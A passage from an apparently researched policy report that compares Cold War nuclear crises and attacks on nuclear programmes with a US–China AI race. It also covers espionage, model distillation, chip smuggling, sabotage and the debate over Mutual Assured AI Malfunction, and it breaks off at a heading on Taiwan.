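For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of position especially dangerous, because a country with a monopoly has a reason to attack before losing it.

Some Americans did want to attack first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended in 1947 that the country revise its definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, pointed out the recommendation to President Truman and told him that the decision was political. Truman never adopted the policy, and later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace. In 1950 the Air Force dismissed the head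 of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for recommending preventive war in an interview.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes this restraint mainly to Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. But an attack would also have been difficult. According to Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the United States had two bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could finish two a day, so preparing the whole arsenal would have taken almost a month. In a practice attack on an American city in January 1949, half the simulated bombs fell more than 10,000 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy it.

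The US government estimated that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight.

The Soviet Union challenged the United States before it had an atomic bomb of its own. In June 1948 it cut the road, rail and canal routes from western Germany to Berlin. Stalin was worried about the creation of a West German state allied with Washington, and if he had waited for his own bomb, that state would already have existed. He kept the confrontation limited. Soviet forces left the air routes open, didn't jam the radars that guided the Western airlift, and made no preparations for war. In May 1949 he ended the blockade without getting what he wanted. Avey thinks fear of the American bomb was part of the reason,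 though he found little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking during the crisis.

The main American military signal was sending about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and newspapers reported the landings, including in *Blockade of Berlin* on 19 July. But none of the bombers sent to Britain could carry an atomic bomb. That same week, according to CrimeReads, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman refused, and the government had no formal policy on using them until September. Judged by the bombers alone, the United States would have seemed more ready for nuclear war than it was.

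After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, senior US officials continued to take the idea of preventive war seriously until about 1954, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment, but he decided against it.

Katzke and Futerman say that the case for racing to superintelligence depends on it being, like nuclear weapons, a single invention that shifts the balance of power immediately. But the shift in the 1940s took years, because the United States still had to build bombs and aircraft and train crews after the physicists finished. If AI follows the same course, a monopoly could end before its owner can exploit it. Software is much easier to copy than bombers are to build, though, so the owner of a new model could have thousands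 of copies working within days.

### The missile gap, Berlin and Cuba, 1957–62

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of such missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". The United States was in fact ahead, and in September 1961, after studying new satellite photographs, the CIA reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

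The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistaken belief that his country was ahead in missiles, because it gave him leverage. In November 1958 he demanded that Western forces leave Berlin within six months, and he repeated the demand in June 1961. Kennedy called up reservists and asked for an extra $3.25 billion for defence. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had by then studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force. The United States therefore also considered striking first, even though it was ahead, but Kennedy never ordered an attack.

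A year later Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect the island from an American invasion and to narrow the real gap cheaply, since he had plenty of missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba but few that could reach it from the Soviet Union. Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and put American nuclear bombers on their highest alert of the Cold War. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. American officials had not known that Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

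The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger from AGI comes before it arrives, while governments are guessing at each other's abilities (Kreps and colleagues). She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. The missile gap scare supports her argument, but the Cuban missile crisis counts against it. By October 1961 the American government had publicly announced its superiority, which probably gave Khrushchev more reason to risk putting missiles in Cuba. Accurate information about who leads in AI could similarly reassure the leader and alarm everyone else.

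### China's first bomb, 1963–69

In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme with Taiwan's help. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his government planned to respond.

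In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Taiwan's forces, air strikes and a small nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman called open force unrealistic, since China might retaliate and would probably break any promise it made under pressure. He thought it could work much better with Soviet help. American officials repeatedly raised the subject with Moscow, but the Soviet government wasn't interested. Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

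Washington also talked to Taiwan about attacking China's nuclear sites. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president and later president himself, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a suspected reactor site deep inside China, without being shot down. The CIA and Taiwan agreed to set up a joint group to study such raids, but its records are still unavailable.

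The most influential argument against an attack came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In his first study, he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American nuclear forces could devastate China but China could not do the same to the United States. He therefore expected China to remain cautious and use its bombs to deter attacks and gain prestige. In a second study, in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

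President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided on 15 September 1964 not to launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack on China's nuclear facilities. China tested its first atomic bomb a month later. The United States had used only spy planes and satellites against the program.

Poor intelligence would have undermined any attack. The first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium, which they thought only a reactor at Baotou could supply. Robert Johnson believed the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had produced its first suitable material by January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou alone would probably have left China with enough uranium for its bomb. In late August, seven weeks before the test, the CIA still thought it would not take place that year. Analysts who judge a Chinese AI programme by its visible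 data centres could make a similar mistake if an important advance came from elsewhere.

After China's nuclear test, the United States relied on surveillance, military containment and restrictions on selling advanced technology to China, much as it does now with AI. China did not become more aggressive, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on its nuclear program would have done far more harm than good.

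The Soviet Union went further in August 1969, when it threatened China's nuclear sites and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on them. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river that March, and Moscow had sent more divisions to the frontier. China dispersed its leaders and put its forces on alert, but it also agreed to talks. It had a small nuclear arsenal and no missile that could reach Moscow. Nobody has established whether the Soviet leaders were bluffing. They made their threats during a border conflict and five years after China's first nuclear test, so a technical advance was probably not the main cause.

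### The missile shield and the war scare of 1983

President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The technology did not exist, and many American scientists doubted that it ever would. But Soviet leaders worried that even an imperfect defence could stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. The United States was also about to station fast, accurate missiles in West Germany.

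In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about whether Moscow expected an attack.

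Soviet leaders could have copied the shield, built more missiles to overwhelm it, or negotiated. They mostly planned cheap countermeasures and tried to negotiate limits on the American programme. A summit in 1986 failed over those limits, but a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles followed in 1987. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described.

Of these cases, this one most closely matches fear of an AI system that nobody has yet built. The shield was a distant threat, so Moscow had time to respond. The most dangerous moments came from ordinary military activity and a faulty warning system, when each government already expected the worst of the other.

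### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have been more willing to use force against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The table lists the main attacks on nuclear facilities, mostly from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, plus the recent attacks on Iran.

| Years | Attacker | Target | Setting | Did the target country have nuclear weapons? |
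|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | German-controlled plant in Norway | World war | No |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War | No |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Surprise raid | No |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War | No |
| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Gulf War | No |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | Gulf War | Yes |
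| 1993 and 1998 | United States, with Britain in 1998 | Sites in Iraq | Disputes over inspections | No |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor in Syria | Surprise raid | No |
| 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | Sites in Iran | Air campaigns | No |

Israel is the only nuclear-armed country on the list. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona when American aircraft were already bombing Iraq, and none of them came close to hitting it.

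For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely when the two countries had already fought a violent conflict, when the target country had a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests conflicted. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the same data and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in other data.

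They found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation prevented attacks. But Fuhrmann reports that these concerns mattered in individual cases. India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States decided not to attack North Korea in 1994 partly because of the expected military consequences, according to his account. Such concerns can therefore stop a particular attack without producing a general pattern. The retaliation in the data is also almost entirely conventional, since none of the target countries had nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the result about whether China's arsenal would deter an American attack or the American arsenal would deter a Chinese one.

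Attacks may be becoming more common. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* counts attacks between 1942 and 2023 and finds a rising trend. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national weapons programmes.

It is much less clear that attacks work. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, eight months after an Iranian raid had barely damaged it. The bombing killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq then started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and in 1991 American bombers missed some of its facilities because Washington did not know they existed. The raid on Syria in 2007 was more successful. The Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on a single facility, and Fuhrmann warned that Iran would be a harder target because it had many.

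Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with bombs designed to destroy deep bunkers. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and several at an American base in Qatar, before a ceasefire on 24 June. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and inspectors lost track of some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran responded by striking Gulf states and stopping most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed the strait's closure as a consequence that might deter Washington from attacking, but the risk did not deter it, as his statistical work with Kreps would suggest.

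### War, crisis and restraint

Of these cases among the great powers, only Japan's decision in 1941 led to war. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the Soviet threats of 1969 and the alerts of 1983, governments moved forces to signal resolve or prepare for the worst. The United States ultimately showed restraint over the Soviet bomb in the 1940s and the Chinese bomb in the 1960s. War, crisis and restraint need separate forecasts, because what prevents one may encourage another.

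*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) reports that, among pairs of nuclear-armed states, a shift from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. For example, an annual probability of 1% would rise to 10.5%. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Countries may take more risks in small confrontations when neither fears a disarming strike. Few countries have nuclear weapons, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For Taiwan, the finding suggests that a secure Chinese deterrent could make a war over AI less likely but military signalling more common.

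The existing balance of power also seems to matter. *Unfair fights* uses a bargaining model to show that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger, and that a rising country approaching or passing its rival is less of a problem than scholars have long assumed. The attacks on Iraq and Syria fit this well, though Japan attacked a much stronger country. On this evidence, the current gap of some months between American and Chinese AI is less worrying than a large American lead would be if China were about to erase it.

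### Rivalries that stayed quiet

To estimate how dangerous rivalries over technology are, one has to count those in which little happened. People looking for precedents tend to start with famous crises, which makes conflict seem more likely than it is. Suppose there had been 50 such rivalries, that eight of them caused a crisis, and that two of those crises led to war. A historian who studied only the crises would find that a quarter of them led to war, although only 4% of the rivalries did.

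The United States and Japan were rivals over computer chips in the 1980s. Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. Washington negotiated an agreement on prices and market access in 1986, put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods the next year, and helped pay for a research consortium of American chipmakers. Neither country moved any military forces. American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s.

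But Japan was an ally that hosted American bases and relied on American protection. Fuhrmann finds that countries were also less likely to attack the nuclear programmes of states with which they had better relations. It is unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s, and Israel did not attack Algeria's, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The chip dispute shows that losing a technological lead need not cause a military crisis, but it offers little guidance about China.

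The Soviet Union's long struggle to keep up in computing is a better guide to what chip controls might lead to than the oil embargo on Japan. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. The Soviet Union fell years behind. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's computers, and its spies stole Western technology that it could not buy. By the early 1980s some of its senior officers feared that Western electronics would make conventional weapons almost as effective as nuclear ones. The Soviet Union never went to war over this. It had a secure nuclear deterrent, and it fell behind gradually, so attacking never looked much better than waiting.

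There is also a bias in the other direction. Governments conceal their near misses, so dangerous periods can look calm until documents or testimony emerge. The first public documentary evidence that Kennedy had considered attacking China's nuclear sites appeared in 1988. That year his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed the discussions as mere talk, but later documents showed that Bundy had led the effort. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant but cancelled it at the last minute.

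### How far the comparisons hold

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which frustrates people who want lessons for policy. The cases here are few, and they aren't fully independent, because Kennedy and Khrushchev dealt with each other over Berlin, Cuba and China. Kennedy was more alarmed about the Chinese bomb than his successor was, and he probably never saw Robert Johnson's study. Burr and Richelson say nobody can know whether Kennedy would have ordered an attack if he had lived, so even the clearest example of restraint may have depended on who was president.

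AI is also harder than a nuclear programme to identify and attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (in Kreps et al.) point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and its facilities are visible, while civilian and military AI are often the same. A government that wanted to stop a rival's military AI might therefore have to attack much of the rival's civilian computing too.

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably how quickly rivals catch up. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and China took 19. Chinese companies now match the best American AI models in less than a year. The American government spent about 20 months considering whether to attack China's nuclear programme, from Kennedy's instructions in January 1963 to the decision of September 1964. If it took that long over a rival's AI, the models that had caused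 the alarm would be obsolete before it decided. A shorter deadline would make an attack harder to plan, but would also leave less time for someone like Robert Johnson to show that the threat was smaller than it seemed.

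## What would spies and security services do before armies moved?

A government that feared a rival's AI could act long before it had to choose between waiting and war. It could recruit someone inside a laboratory, copy a model, buy banned chips through front companies or interfere with the rival's computers. These operations cost much less than a military attack, and a government can deny involvement. States also treat a certain amount of spying as normal, so catching a spy usually leads only to a trial or some expulsions.

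A country that is behind in AI can steal from the leader to catch up, or sabotage the leader to slow it down. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. China has an AI industry that can use what it steals, which may be why most of the recent American accusations against it concern copying and smuggling.

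From least to most severe, the options are recruiting insiders and copying methods, stealing model weights and smuggling chips, cyber-sabotage, and physical sabotage. There is less public evidence for the more severe options.

### Insiders and copied methods

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google let thousands of employees see them. The jury found that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, but its verdict doesn't show that a Chinese intelligence service recruited him.

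American intelligence looks for insiders too. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch, though it was not looking for AI specialists in particular.

A developer can distil a rival's model without an insider, by training its own model on the answers the rival's model gives to any customer. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency made the American accusations of distillation official in a joint advisory, which described "aggressive, industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million prompts from over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew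 of. Chen and Zhang (2026) report both accusations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The February figures average about 670 prompts an account, which might not look very different from a busy customer's use.

China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives some support to the charge of double standards. American companies have trained models on pirated books, and the American company Thinking Machines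 reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment cards and secrecy that it says some developers rely on. It holds the account records behind these claims, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Even if its figures are right, they don't measure how much of China's progress depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Better policing of accounts would stop only some distillation, because developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model.

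### Stolen weights and smuggled chips

A thief who got a model's weights would have the model itself instead of an imitation. None of the distillation claims involves stolen weights, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Security at the laboratories has been weak in the past. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of their work, but not the models. The company believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the public.

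One defence is to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. The theft in AI 2027, about 2.5 terabytes in under two hours, would require data to leave at roughly 350 megabytes a second. At one megabyte a second it would take about four weeks, and someone would be much more likely to notice.

Stolen weights are of limited use without chips to run them. The smuggling cases have gone further in court than the distillation claims, although most of the accusations are still unproven. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he sold more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, while telling manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. They cite emails, bank records and an order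 for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment, and the court documents did not yet name a lawyer for him (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

At the price in that order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips at the usual eight per server. That is fewer than developers use to train a frontier model, but the larger cases could reach that scale. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At the same price, each billion dollars would buy about 28,000 chips.

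By late 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. It was also investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, but had not announced charges against the company or its chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Taiwan has also brought cases. In September its prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

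In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). An advocacy group organised their letter. Nvidia says it works with law enforcement and that its help has led to prosecutions.

Chips can also reach Chinese companies without forged documents. CBS News found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States held advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Commerce Department has since announced that exports of advanced chips to five more countries will need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States,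 according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

### Sabotage

The best-known case of cyber-sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet, software that damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The operators' screens showed normal readings while the machines broke. Researchers and journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

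China and the United States each accuse the other of hacking networks that would matter in a crisis. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden for years in the systems of American power, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those services later. Beijing denied it. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The American embassy did not directly address the accusation but repeated American complaints about Chinese hacking. Neither case involved AI laboratories, but AI data centres depend on the same kinds of infrastructure.

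Physical sabotage could start with a severed cable or a damaged grid connection. Delaney points out that a state could hire local criminals to do this and hide its own role. Attackers have already hit data centres in open war. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### What protection costs

Laboratories can protect their models by giving fewer people access to them. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects and put fingerprint locks on some rooms. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes much further, with a design for running finished models behind hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks engineers could build such a centre with proven technology. But its users would have to accept limited connections, software that rarely changes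 and little physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and trials. The design also protects only models in use. Researchers developing a model have to change it constantly, and they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes if they can't see each other's work.

Vetting staff is harder still, because so many of the best people come from the rival country. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States. Excluding people by nationality would do more damage than most spies could.

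The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows how broad suspicion can frighten scientists. Prosecutors won some espionage cases, but several cases against academics collapsed, including one against Gang Chen of MIT. When Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Suspicion had worse consequences in an older case. In 1950 American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communism and took away his security clearance. They let him leave in 1955 for China, where he became a leader of its missile programme.

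Both countries are also drawing their companies closer to the state. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives and advisers as reserve officers, including two with ties to OpenAI and one from Meta. Such arrangements can bring government security expertise to a laboratory, but they also make it easier for a rival to treat civilian researchers as part of the armed forces.

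China restricts travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports said that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports. These restrictions make it harder for foreign agencies to recruit Chinese researchers, but they limit the researchers' freedom and cut them off from colleagues abroad. Each country also learns less about the other's work, which can lead frightened governments to misjudge how far behind they are.

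### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate others through superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The three present MAIM both as a description of what great powers would do anyway and as a policy governments should adopt.

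The escalation ladder starts with espionage. If a state found a threatening AI project, it could move to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to disrupt a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and then physical attacks, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI.

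For this to be stable, each side has to know the escalation ladder, be able to observe and disrupt the other's projects, and be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. Under the proposal, companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and governments would develop inspections that could eventually replace some of the spying.

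MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, because it threatens an attack before a rival finishes building an AI system, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and argue that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by nuclear standards.

### Would anyone see it coming?

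A government can count a rival's data centres from space, but it can't see a new algorithm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better methods instead of more chips. Arnold also thinks China can monitor American AI work more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at Western laboratories is lax and China's system is closed.

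An intelligence service could miss a rival's breakthrough or raise a false alarm, and false alarms are a serious problem because real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that the service would notice 90% of real breakthroughs but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. When it raised the alarm, the chance that it was right would be only 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. These numbers are invented, but any service watching for a rare event has this difficulty unless it raises very few false alarms.

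Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether MAIM makes things worse. That depends on whether governments that have planned and rehearsed sabotage would be more willing to use it on weak evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND think they would. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, a situation that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes them as calling "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

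### Where is the line?

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, starts from the usual conditions for deterrence: a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. A red line is less obvious in AI development, which is a series of small steps, than in a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader in AI to use "salami slicing", with no single step large enough to justify an attack.

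Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI with no people involved. This is much more specific than "AGI", though a laboratory could approach it gradually by handing over research tasks one at a time. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

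The example of the American power grid is less reassuring than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. It is unclear how much interference with the grid would cross the line, but everyone agrees that shutting it down is hostile, whereas most governments still regard training an AI model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

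### Would the threat work?

The threat of sabotage deters the leader only if the leader would lose more by racing and being sabotaged than by stopping. Rehman and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because a state loses its AI programme either way. Suppose success is worth 10 to the leader and sabotage would work 80% of the time. If failure brings no further loss, racing is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the leader races. If failure adds a loss of 3, from wasted investment and a worse relationship with the rival, racing is worth −0.4 and the leader stops. Even without that loss, the leader would stop if the rival offered a joint slowdown worth more than 2.

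Hendrycks and Khoja rely on both kinds of incentive. They argue that the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked, and that the threat of attack would make both sides more interested in an agreement they could verify. They also say that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop superintelligence, provided it pushed developers towards less dangerous methods.

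The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. If the leading country had already built a powerful AI, it might also be able to block the attack, as Rehman and colleagues point out, so the threat of sabotage would be weakest when the rival most needed it.

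Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter. But they also want early, mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack can't do that very well, because a leader that can't tell it from an accident or a criminal's work won't know what it is supposed to stop. If the leader does recognize the warning, the attacker has given up much of the deniability that made sabotage safer than force.

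Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such attacks. His figures also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is the case that could lead to war.

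The current American lead is also about six months, so a delay that long could let China catch up. But it wouldn't end the race unless the two governments used the time to reach an agreement.

### Riding it out

RAND researchers have proposed the opposite approach, in which a country makes its AI industry hard to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller based their Rideout strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. It also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for the rest of society against AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, which meant neither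 could gain by striking first.

Much of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat. In that case, a country that can absorb attacks has little reason to panic. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Protected data centres would then help the leader secure that advantage, and its rivals would have no easy way to stop it.

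The two strategies therefore conflict on how secure a laboratory should be. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival can see what the laboratory is doing and has an option short of missiles. But weak security also lets in ordinary thieves, and a rival can't easily tell why a laboratory is strengthening its defences. By Frelinger and Mueller's reasoning, moving American AI data centres underground would make the country harder to attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that other states might see the move as preparation for a bid to dominate them.

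## How could a dispute over AI or chips reach Taiwan?

American AI data centres are spread across a continent, so a saboteur would struggle to disable them all. But most of the chips inside them come from a few factories on Taiwan's west coast. A government that wanted to slow American AI could attack those factories or try to take them over. It could also cut the island off to force concessions, or send ships and aircraft there to show its anger about something else. These routes depend on different assumptions, especially about whether the factories would still work.

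### What Taiwan still makes

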